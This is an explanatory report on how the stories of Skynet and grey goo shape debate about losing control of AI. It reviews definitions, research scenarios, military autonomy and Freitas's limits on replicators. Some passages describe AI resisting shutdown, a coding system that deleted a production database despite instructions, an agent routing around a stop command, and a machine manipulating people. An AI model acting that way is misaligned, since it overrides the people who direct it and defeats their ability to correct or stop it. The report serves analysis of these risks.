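# Skynet and grey goo: what stories of runaway machines assume, and how researchers of AI risk criticise them

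## What the stories claim and what they take for granted

Skynet is the military computer in the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. When its operators try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war and then sends armed machines after the survivors. Grey goo is a hypothetical mass of microscopic machines that build copies of themselves from the materials around them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the name in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The fear is that such machines would keep copying themselves until they had consumed the living world.

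Neither Skynet nor grey goo exists, but they matter to the debate about real AI because so many people start from them. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer and researcher on AI risk, reported in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. People in AI policy still often treat the whole subject as close to science fiction, according to *AI Loss of Control Risk* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a policy institute. The interviewer in IST's *Q&A* (2026) on that work also opens with a robot uprising.

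The law has begun to address loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Senate. A legislator who pictures Skynet will watch for different warning signs than one who pictures a coding tool that ignores instructions.

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised the worry about runaway machines well before *The Terminator* came out in 1984.

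### What "loss of control" means

Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, or that such systems have left them unable to secure what they care about. Official texts mostly define it more narrowly, and they differ on how bad the outcome must be to count.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, the systems would need capabilities that could undermine control, such as evading oversight, and a propensity to use them harmfully. People would also have to deploy the systems with the access and permissions to do damage.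 This last condition is easy to forget when thinking of Skynet, but it is met in the films too, where people gave Skynet control of the missiles.

The EU code sets a lower bar, requiring only that people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues show how much the wording matters with a real case, in which a coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The case arguably fits the EU wording, but it does not fit the International AI Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. They also found the report's 2025 edition unclear on whether control counts as lost when people could still recover it at enormous cost. The main text of the 2026 edition includes such cases, though the glossary keeps the older phrase, "no clear path to regaining control".

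*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, centres its definition of loss of control on failed human oversight and adds that the consequences must be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which, read literally, could cover a fairly ordinary malfunction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research topic.

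Stix and colleagues propose a three-level scale for loss of control. *Deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as human extinction would be. Despite all its killing, Skynet arguably falls short of the strict level, because the survivors eventually win in the first film's future, but grey goo would reach it if nothing stopped it.

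Researchers also describe loss of control in different ways. Bengio and colleagues confine their discussion to *active* loss, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, and set aside *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) collect further disagreements from the literature about whether the loss is quick or builds up over years and whether anybody or anything intends it. Some researchers redefine control as the ability to set and achieve goals.

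An *agent* is a system that pursues goals by choosing actions over many steps. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and it can arise without malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Malfunctions can also cause a loss of control, and Stix and colleagues expect that they would still occur even if someone solved the alignment problem.

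An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Barrett and colleagues include in this category the lasting disempowerment of humanity and a collapse from which civilisation could not recover.

### Four assumptions

The familiar picture of a runaway machine rests on several assumptions that audiences seldom examine separately. The following list is this report's own, and none of the authors above presents it in this form.

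1. **One agent with goals of its own.** The danger comes from a single system that pursues something for itself.
2. **Opposed sides.** People stand on one side and the machine on the other.
3. **A sudden break.** There is a moment before which people have control and after which they do not.
4. **A machine that no longer needs people.** It can run, copy and supply itself without them.

Each of these can be accepted or rejected separately, even in a very small case. Suppose a woman owns a program that buys shares in a shipping company. She wants it to stop, but it keeps buying.

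The program may keep buying because her stop command goes to an account she closed last year, and it is just following its rule to buy whenever the price dips. In that case, there is no agent in any interesting sense. Or perhaps two programs at two firms each treat the other's purchases as a sign that the price will rise, and neither program alone causes the problem. Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can reach a dangerous state even when every AI in it operates exactly as its makers trained it to. The first assumption holds if, instead, training has produced an agent that pursues an ever larger holding and routes its orders around the stop command because a halted account buys nothing. Even this agent need not be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities such as deception by a system's observable outputs alone.

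The owner of that agent is against it, but her broker earns a commission on every order, the other shareholders are delighted with the price, and her business partner thinks the program is right. The second assumption fails here because there are people on both sides of the dispute. It would hold if the orders jammed the exchange and cost everybody money, even with the same program and the same goal.

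Timing also varies independently. The owner may lose control suddenly, if an update removes the spending limit on Tuesday morning and the account is empty by lunchtime. Or she may lose it gradually, by raising the limit a little every quarter, letting go the one employee who understood the settings, and borrowing against the shares. When she finally wants to stop, the stop button still works, but pressing it would ruin her, and nobody could name the date on which she lost control.

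As for the fourth assumption, the program depends on people in almost any realistic version. It needs electricity, money in its account, a broker who accepts its orders and an exchange that opens in the morning, and each of these gives somebody a way to stop the buying. To do without people, it would have to pay for its own servers, copy itself onto them and open new accounts, which means getting past identity checks. If the broker can still cut it off, the owner has lost control in something like the EU code's sense, but not in the sense Bengio and colleagues use. Even so, the program's dependence on people doesn't guarantee that they will stop it, since a broker who earns commission on the trades may choose not to.

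Skynet and grey goo differ on the first assumption. Skynet has a mind and intentions. It becomes self-aware, sees people as a threat and decides to kill them. The goo has neither, and spreads roughly as a fire does. The objection that computers have no will and bear no grudges therefore applies to Skynet but not to the goo. Doubts that any machine could feed, repair and copy itself without human industry apply to both, but more strongly to the goo, because it does nothing else.

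### Illustration, evidence, model

What a story can contribute depends on how people use it. IST's interviewer explains how people might lose control of an AI model by borrowing a line from Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* about going bankrupt gradually and then suddenly. The line is an *illustration* that helps readers picture a pattern. Nobody mistakes the novel for data on AI, and the argument would stand without it.

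People treat a story as evidence when they let its events change their estimate of what will really happen. For example, someone might think AI is more likely to start a nuclear war because Skynet starts one in *The Terminator*.

A story can also be a *model of a causal process*, a chain of steps that a reader can check one by one against the real world. Researchers of AI risk write such stories themselves. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. They counted a passage as a scenario only if it narrated in detail the events that led to the outcome, or argued in detail how an AI system could cause it. Only 12 of the 40 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the economic damage, and four of those 12 end in human extinction.

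*The Terminator* might well pass the test of causal detail. Somebody gives a computer control of nuclear weapons, the computer becomes capable in ways its operators did not expect, they try to shut it down, and it treats the shutdown as an attack. Each step raises a question, such as whether AI systems ever resist shutdown, and the scenario's plausibility depends on answers that have to come from outside the film.

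### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

In his essay, Yudkowsky criticises the use of stories as evidence, including when people are only half aware of doing it. *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an entry on the rationality web forum LessWrong, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction.

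He sees problems with using science fiction as a starting point, even though its writers have thought about the future and nobody claims that the films are true. One problem is that storytellers choose what is fun to watch. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that a film about humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no successor, would be poor entertainment, though this may be much more likely than human heroes defeating robot warriors.

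Yudkowsky thinks correcting for that bias would not be enough, because a story cannot express uncertainty. In his parody, the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A novelist has to pick one weapon, and one of everything else, and each choice makes the story less likely to match the future. If a story has ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a thousand. When people use the film's title to refer to all these choices together, they start to look like a single claim.

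This is in slight tension with the test that Stix and colleagues apply, since they ask for detail. The two are compatible as long as nobody assumes that a scenario is probable because it can be checked. A more detailed scenario is easier to test but less likely to be entirely right, because more of its claims could be wrong.

Yudkowsky's essay argues that asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, yes or no, skips nearly all the reasoning needed to single out that scenario from the other possibilities. He illustrates this with bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds on a claim. He treats the film's scenario as a 100-bit proposition, which starts at odds of roughly 1 to 2<sup>100</sup>. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to 1 to 4, enough to make the scenario worth discussing, and seven more would bring them to 32 to 1. Yudkowsky chose these figures as an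 illustration rather than measuring them, and his argument does not depend on their exact values.

He also complains that the films bring marching robots, a long war and the question of who will win into a conversation, so that people and machines are assumed to be opposed before anybody has argued for it. This leaves out the range of minds that "artificial intelligence" could refer to, and how much depends on the starting conditions. Rejecting the films does not entirely remove their influence. When IST's interviewer tells readers that loss of control, contrary to Hollywood, would probably not come overnight with blinking red lights, the film is still the point of comparison.

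Yudkowsky claims that viewers treat *The Terminator* as a historical case from somewhere else, so that "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" works like a question about a war on Alpha Centauri. He does not think they believe the film is real, and nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. He also caught himself treating fiction as history. Somebody had remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge apparently did not expect brain-computer interfaces to add much to intelligence, and cited a character in one of Vinge's novels who has advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing about a fictional character's equipment.

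Yudkowsky's argument is hard to fault logically, but his psychological evidence is thin. He cites his own conversations and appeals generally to experiments on priming, but he doesn't measure how *The Terminator* affected anyone's estimates. The argument also applies to people who dismiss AI risk as science fiction, because a film is no more a reason to rule out a machine uprising than to expect one. Yudkowsky does leave novelists a small role. How Vinge depicts a character may reflect what Vinge himself expected, and a reader can give that as much weight as Vinge's opinion deserves.

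## Skynet, the military computer that turns on everyone

The first two *Terminator* films explain Skynet's attack in two short speeches. In the 1984 film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the year 2029, describes a powerful new defence computer connected to everything and "trusted to run it all". He says it became intelligent, came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. Reese doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off.

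In *Terminator 2* (1991), a Terminator that now works for the human side gives a fuller history of Skynet. A company called Cyberdyne becomes the main supplier of military computers, and stealth bombers fitted with them fly perfectly without crews. Congress passes a funding bill, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, and people stop making the decisions in strategic defence. The system learns faster and faster and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home.

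People tend to remember Skynet's rebellion and forget most of what led to it. Americans built Skynet for a war against other people, which is why Reese has to explain that it stopped caring about sides. They also deliberately gave it the launch decision, after the bombers had done well. People often remember hatred instead. On a podcast about AI risk in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper dismissed stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity", though neither speech mentions loathing. An article by Dylan Matthews on the news site Vox wrongly said that people built Skynet in order to slaughter people. Both examples come from *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, by the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022).

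### Earlier machines

Other writers had already told parts of this story. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers and sells them everywhere, governments arm them, and they kill every human being except one builder. They can't make more of themselves because somebody has burned the recipe, so they beg the survivor to rediscover it. Čapek contributed the idea of a revolt by artificial workers, whose grievances are those of a human workforce.

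In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States seals a computer inside a mountain and gives it sole control of the nuclear arsenal, so that nobody can interfere with it. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two join up and use the missiles to make people obey. Jones's story added the nuclear computer that nobody can switch off. Unlike Skynet, Colossus aims to rule people, so it needs most of them alive.

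*WarGames* came out in 1983, a year before *The Terminator*. In a drill, too many missile officers fail to turn their launch keys, so the Air Force gives the job to a computer. A teenage hacker starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, and the computer does not distinguish the game from a real war. When a general asks why they can't just unplug it, an engineer explains that the missile silos would register the shutdown as the destruction of headquarters and launch. The film added a computer that threatens nuclear war without hostility, and whose shutdown would set off the attack because of how people had wired the system.

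*The Terminator* combined these parts and made the machine an enemy of everyone, including its owners. The computer also has factories and an army of metal skeletons, and picture editors often use the skeletons to illustrate articles about AI.

### From the cinema to the Pentagon

In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, named a real problem after the film. Speaking at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, he said the armed forces could already build vehicles that drive, fly or dive on their own, and the open question was whether to let them attack. He called this the "terminator conundrum" and asked how anyone can know with certainty what a machine will do if it can kill and has an intelligence of its own (Brookings, 2016).

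The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, pointed out that a smart sea mine already detonates without a person's approval. Selva replied that a mine is robotic but not intelligent. Engineers write its rule, choose the sound that sets it off and test it until they know exactly how it will behave. A weapon that learned for itself what a target sounds like would be different. Selva would let such a weapon learn the sound and find the target, but a person would have to decide whether to attack. He also doubted that the Pentagon knew how to test such a weapon. The Pentagon tests ordinary machines until they break, which does not work for software that learns, so he wanted programs that could report what they had learned.

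Selva's conundrum is whether a weapon may choose to fire at a target, which has little to do with Skynet. The question arises even if the weapon has no goals of its own and obeys its commander in everything else. The film's name made the problem memorable, but it also brought to mind a different one, machines that turn on people. Breaking Defense illustrated its report of the talk, *The Terminator Conundrum*, with a robot army from *Terminator 3*. Selva told a Senate committee in July 2017 that without ethical rules people might unleash robots "that we don't know how to control". IBTimes UK's headline, *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*, added the idea that the robots would be sentient.

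In 2016 Pentagon officials used the film both to warn of what others might build and to explain what they did not intend to build themselves. Selva described a "fairly bright line" against tools that absolve people of the decision to inflict violence, and warned that somebody else might build "something like a Terminator" with no conscience (Garamone, 2016, for the department's news service). In May Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, had asked how the United States should respond if rivals "go to Terminators" and these make decisions faster, "even if they're bad" (quoted in Scharre, 2018, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*). By October Work was telling the *New York Times* that the Pentagon did not envision "killer robots and Skynet" (excerpted in Perlongo, 2016, *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'*). He said its weapons would be more like the comic-book hero Iron Man,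 and there would always be "a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death.

Work's question in May gives reason to doubt his promise in October. If speed wins battles, a country that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. The strategist Peter Singer, quoted in New America's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016), saw a parallel in submarine warfare. The United States entered the First World War partly because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, it ordered its own submarines to do the same to Japanese ships.

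The rules have moved slowly. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but critics find this far too broad and want "meaningful human control". The United Nations has discussed such weapons since 2013, mainly under a Geneva convention on conventional arms (Sauer, 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). The convention's members later gave a group of government experts until the 2026 review conference to work out the elements of an agreement. In July 2026, *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears*, in Hürriyet Daily News, still described a world that could not agree on which guardrails it needed, if any, while the US Defense Department rapidly expanded its use of AI. A break-in by an OpenAI model, on what some people now call "Skynet Day", prompted the article. It treats Cameron's screenplay almost as a forecast, the use of fiction that Yudkowsky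 warned against.

Nuclear command is much closer to the plot, since Skynet's makers let it decide when to launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political and has no means of enforcement. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a president acts on, so a president with ten minutes to decide and only one screen to consult would still formally control the decision.

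The same difficulty has already come up in ordinary war. Hürriyet Daily News describes two Israeli systems. Gospel suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender narrows down lists of potential targets, including people. In *Domination*, the lawyer and programmer Butterick sees no difference in agency between a robot with a laser rifle and an AI that picks targets for a person who controls the weapon. This overstates the similarity, because the person can refuse. How much that matters depends on whether the person has the time and information to refuse, and on what happens to people who do.

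In *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of short essays on military AI, Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) also argue that apocalyptic stories like Skynet's, as well as utopian ones, present AI as unstoppable and so hide the choices of the armies and companies that build it. Marijn Hoijtink's essay describes how armies now introduce technology through constant experiment, which blurs the boundary between developing a weapon and using it. Project Maven, for example, began in 2017 as a US pilot programme for spotting objects in images and became crucial to Ukraine's operations against Russia. A system that grows out of a pilot may never face a vote like the one in *Terminator 2*, where Congress passes a bill and Skynet goes online on a known date.

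### What the critics say is beside the point

Many researchers object that the Terminator picture misidentifies the danger. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, starts with a familiar kind of news story, in which Stephen Hawking warns that the rise of robots may be disastrous, below a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The institute finds up to three misconceptions in such articles, about consciousness, evil and robots.

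The institute argues that people should worry about what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious, since a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm even if it feels nothing. It disagrees with readers who conclude from this that machines can't have goals and therefore can't be dangerous. Its example is a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as pursuit of a target, and which is dangerous even if it has no purpose of its own.

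The institute holds that "the real worry isn't malevolence, but competence". People who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants whose nest they flood, and a very capable machine with goals that differ from ours could treat us the same way. It would need an internet connection but no robots. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate leaders or pay people to do physical work without telling them what it was for.

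These arguments show that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness or hatred. But they don't explain how a machine would come to have the wrong goal, since the missile has exactly the goal its designers intended. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, explains how this could happen without the machine becoming conscious. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell describes a "standard model" in which people specify an objective and build a machine to achieve it. He thinks this model is a mistake, because it is safe only if people specify the objective completely and correctly. If they leave something out, the more intelligent the machine is, the more likely it is to achieve the faulty objective.

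Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, ends by warning against confident dismissal. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of atomic power "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The Future of Life Institute tells the same anecdote but also recalls the fusion plants and flying cars that never arrived. An expert's wrong dismissal of one technology is weak evidence about whether another will succeed.

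Butterick uses the term "Skynet fallacy" for expecting AI to do what makes good cinema. He asks why a machine intelligence would use its resources to manufacture humanoid soldiers when simpler methods that need less exist. He also shows how the image of a robot army can help people who want to do nothing about AI's risks. A US congressman, arguing for light regulation, said that AI's potential harms "do not include an army of evil robots". That may well be true, but it doesn't address any of the harms on the Future of Life Institute's list.

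### The case for saying yes

Skluug thinks the critics have gone too far. The post also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. It starts with Piper's podcast appearance, in which the host played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper said that AI risk does not look much like the film. Skluug would have said yes, apart from the time travel, because the films and the serious argument rest on the same two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals.

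The post is most convincing when it points out that Skynet, in the script, is defending itself. Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat, and in the second film it attacks when they try to shut it down. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays its assassin with no emotion at all. Critics say that the films show spontaneous hatred, while the real concern is a machine that removes people because they are in its way. Skluug suspects that these critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, where a machine gives a speech comparing humanity to a plague. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, also kills for a practical reason. The astronauts discuss switching it off, and it believes this would endanger the mission.

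Skluug accepts some objections to comparing AI risk to *Terminator*. The time travel is absurd, but people who ask whether the two are alike aren't asking about time travel. The films also barely try to show an intelligence far above the human level, because people would have no chance against one and the story wouldn't work. Skluug thinks the possibility of such an intelligence makes the real risk "worse than Terminator".

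The dispute over Matthews's article shows how easily denying a resemblance to the film can mislead. The article contrasted the film with two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". In a comment under skluug's post, a writer who is evidently Matthews concedes the point and admits to not having seen the film for a while.

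Skluug also argues that denying the resemblance is dishonest and won't work. A speaker who says AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, and then describes machines killing everyone, will leave the audience wondering what they have misunderstood. The honesty argument is strong against anyone who privately thinks the resemblance is close. The claim that denial won't work is much weaker, because Skluug, who disclaims any relevant expertise, offers no evidence of how listeners react. The main precedent is asteroid defence, which gained political support around the time of the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, but astronomers had by then also watched a comet hit Jupiter. The example comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who was not optimistic about repeating that success with other risks.

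Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate the script from the popular image of the film, since Skluug is right about what the characters say and the Future of Life Institute is right about the headlines. A speaker who answers "yes" will confirm the image of marching robots for people who already have it in mind, while "no" will sound to others like a denial that machines could kill people. Engineers and policy staff may also lose interest sooner than a general audience when the film is mentioned. It would be better for speakers to say which part they mean.

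### Which parts of the plot survive

The objections rule out the metal army, the malice and the evenly matched war. The scenario doesn't need self-awareness either. In the second film, self-awareness matters because it frightens the operators, but to respond to them, Skynet only needs to represent itself as something people can switch off.

Much of the Skynet story remains plausible. People delegate a dangerous decision to a machine because it did well on easier tasks. It learns things they did not foresee, and they notice late. Selva had the same worry when he asked how to test a weapon that learns. The later films suggest that stopping one project isn't enough. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), the heroes have prevented Skynet, but a cyberwarfare system called Legion takes its place, presumably because armies still wanted one.

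Skynet's turn against everyone also makes sense in Russell's terms, as the result of a badly specified goal. Suppose its builders told it to remove threats to the defence network and made no exception for themselves. It behaves as they want while only the enemy threatens the network, but when its own operators try to shut it down on 29 August, they count as threats too. This is only one reading, since the films never state Skynet's objective.

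Skynet's resistance to shutdown is harder to judge. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will share intermediate aims such as staying in operation, would explain the resistance without assuming that Skynet hates people. Whether real systems behave this way has to be tested by experiment. *WarGames* illustrates how a shutdown can be dangerous even if the system doesn't resist it.

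### Skynet and the four assumptions

The plot of the *Terminator* films depends on Skynet being a single agent with its own goals. In *Terminator 3* it has spread to thousands of servers and has no core for the heroes to destroy, but it still acts as one agent. The real military cases don't require such an agent, since a system like Gospel can help to kill the wrong people without having goals of its own.

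The films are only partly about humanity against machines. At the start, the opposing sides are the United States and Russia. Humanity becomes one side only because Skynet attacks all of it. Skynet exploits the old hostility to do this, relying on Russian missiles to destroy its American enemies. The machines aren't fully united either, since the hero's protector in the second film is a Terminator.

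In *Terminator 2*, the break comes suddenly, at 2:14 in the morning. By then people had taken no part in the decisions for more than three weeks, and bombers had been flying without crews even before that. People discovered how little control they had left only after the break. If they had tried to shut Skynet down on 5 August, they might have succeeded, or they might have found out sooner that they couldn't.

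The assumption that the machine no longer needs people is the weakest part of the story. A computer in 1997 depended on power stations and parts factories run by people, and a nuclear war would have wrecked both. The first film partly accounts for this, because Skynet keeps some survivors alive as slave labour. Čapek's robots face the same problem as soon as they have won. Butterick expects a dominating AI to leave people in place, since somebody has to maintain the power grid and people are plentiful and easy to manipulate. Such a machine would have good reason to avoid a war and keep its human workers content, perhaps for a very long time.

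## Grey goo, the machine that copies itself without end

Engineers call a self-copying machine, like those that make up grey goo, a *replicator*. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what such a machine has to contain. In his design, a constructor builds whatever a set of instructions describes, in this case a second machine. A copier then duplicates the instructions, and a controller runs these two steps in order and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the machine uses its instructions first as a plan and then as a text to copy, they don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would need to contain another description, and so on forever. Biologists later found that living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

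Researchers have built simple replicators. Freitas and Merkle (2004) report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that mechanical parts first assembled themselves into copies in the 1950s, and that by 2004 Lego machines could replicate on their own in a laboratory. The Lego machines are harmless because somebody has to supply the bricks. The fear that self-replicating machines could displace living things is much older. Freitas and Merkle list writers who expressed it from the 1910s onwards, and they quote Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories send out search teams for the last scraps of raw material.

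### What Drexler claimed

Drexler's replicator in *Engines of Creation* is smaller than a living cell. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he describes an *assembler*, a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm follows instructions on a tape to place groups of atoms, which conveyors bring in. A replicator would need several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms in total and assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms per second, the machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

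The warning about grey goo comes several chapters later. Drexler wrote that artificial bacteria able to live on almost anything could spread like blowing pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He added a condition that people often leave out, "at least if we make no preparation". He described the danger as an accident, and said that people could not risk certain kinds of accident with these machines.

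Drexler used the name "grey goo" to make a point about value, that a replicator might outcompete all living things and still be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. The mass didn't have to be grey or gooey. He did not say that the disaster was likely, or that the machines would have any purpose beyond copying.

### From one machine to the mass of the Earth

Drexler's best-known calculation comes from a different chapter, about how cheaply such machines could make things. A single replicator floats in a bottle of suitable chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Each copy does the same, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, it has doubled 36 times, and there are 2<sup>36</sup> machines, or about 69 billion.

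All 69 billion would fit on a fingertip. If Drexler's billion atoms are all carbon, one machine weighs about 2 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kilograms, and the whole population weighs 1.4 milligrams, about as much as a coarse grain of sand. With the same mass per machine, the doubling continues like this:

| Doublings | Time since the start | Number of machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 hours | 6.9 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 1.4 milligrams |
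| 66 | 18 hours 20 minutes | 7.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.5 tonnes |
| 106 | 29 hours 27 minutes | 8.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg, more than all the carbon in living things |
| 138 | 38 hours 20 minutes | 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> kg, more than the Earth |

This agrees with Drexler's own figures, in which the machines weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. At every stage, half of the machines are less than 17 minutes old. Someone who weighed them all after ten hours would not see the danger.

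The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that every machine has the atoms and energy for its next copy. Drexler pointed out that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before the end. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas was the first to estimate in detail the other limits that apply outside a bottle.

### How fast could the goo really spread?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) asked how quickly replicators could convert the living world into copies of themselves. *Ecophagy* means the eating of an ecosystem. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of carbon, so the machines in the table would run out of it during the 106th doubling. They couldn't just switch to ordinary rock, because it contains very little carbon and its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth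 of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for such machines typically need at least 100,000 watts. Freitas also considered replicators that live on rock surfaces and run on sunlight. Even with perfect spacing, they would need about 2.6 years to build up a mass equal to that of life on land. These limits rule out the last line of the table, but the living world could still be at risk.

Freitas found that a replicator that copies itself in 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours if heat and distance did not limit it. Some obstacles would only slow it down. For example, his machines need more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Crowding would also make growth much slower if only the machines at the edge of the mass could reach fresh material, because the population would no longer double at regular intervals.

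Distance also limits how fast the machines could spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need more than three weeks to get from one side of the Earth to the other. Freitas calculates that they could cover the planet in 40 minutes if they were released from a million evenly spaced sites. A laboratory accident has only one release site, so somebody would have to plan the faster spread.

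The most restrictive limit in the paper is waste heat. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machinery releases about 100 megajoules, a typical figure for the designs people could then foresee. For a biosphere of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, that makes 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, most of it in the last few doublings. The Earth can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. At an average surface temperature of *T* kelvin, the planet radiates about 2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> × *T*<sup>4</sup> watts. Sunlight already accounts for 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of this, and the machines can only use what is left. The last doubling therefore takes at least

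*t* = 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> / (2.8 × 10<sup>7</sup> × *T*<sup>4</sup> − 1.75 × 10<sup>17</sup>) seconds.

In this simple model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the undisturbed Earth has an average temperature of 281 kelvin, or about 8°C. If the machines' last doubling takes 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 19 months, they warm the Earth by 4°C. If it takes about two weeks, the average temperature reaches the boiling point of water, and the heat cooks the material the machines digest.

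Freitas estimates that the whole process would take about 20 months at 4°C of warming. By his own table, the last doubling alone would take roughly that long. Each earlier doubling would take half as long as the one after it, so together they would add about another 20 months, giving people even more warning than he says.

The heat limit also applies early. In one of his examples, the machines copy themselves every 100 seconds and can't let the average temperature rise above 27°C. They have to slow down once their mass reaches 0.001% of the biosphere's, and the remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months.

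The replicators therefore face a trade-off between speed and avoiding detection. Fast ones give off so much heat that satellites would detect it, while slow ones take years, which gives people time to find them by taking samples. Very slow ones might not even outpace new plant growth, which Freitas estimates would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass a year.

### How much the limits depend on the design

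The heat argument depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler thought nearly reversible chemistry might in principle need only 0.1 megajoules, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the oceans. Freitas replies that nobody has a design that efficient. Even after a very long evolution, plants and microbes use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. That is a good reason to doubt that early machines would do much better, though it doesn't prove that later ones couldn't.

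In one of Freitas's scenarios, "grey dust", tiny replicators float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. They block out the sun in about two days. Instruments of the time could detect them once they blocked 1% of the light, but they would block all of it only about three and a half hours later. After that the dust grows more slowly because the machines shade one another. Better dust monitors would give an earlier warning. Freitas proposes catching the dust with nets of ultrathin fibres, carried by other tiny machines. For early detection to be of much use, the nets would have to be built beforehand, and he would keep an 88-kilogram load ready at each of a million sites.

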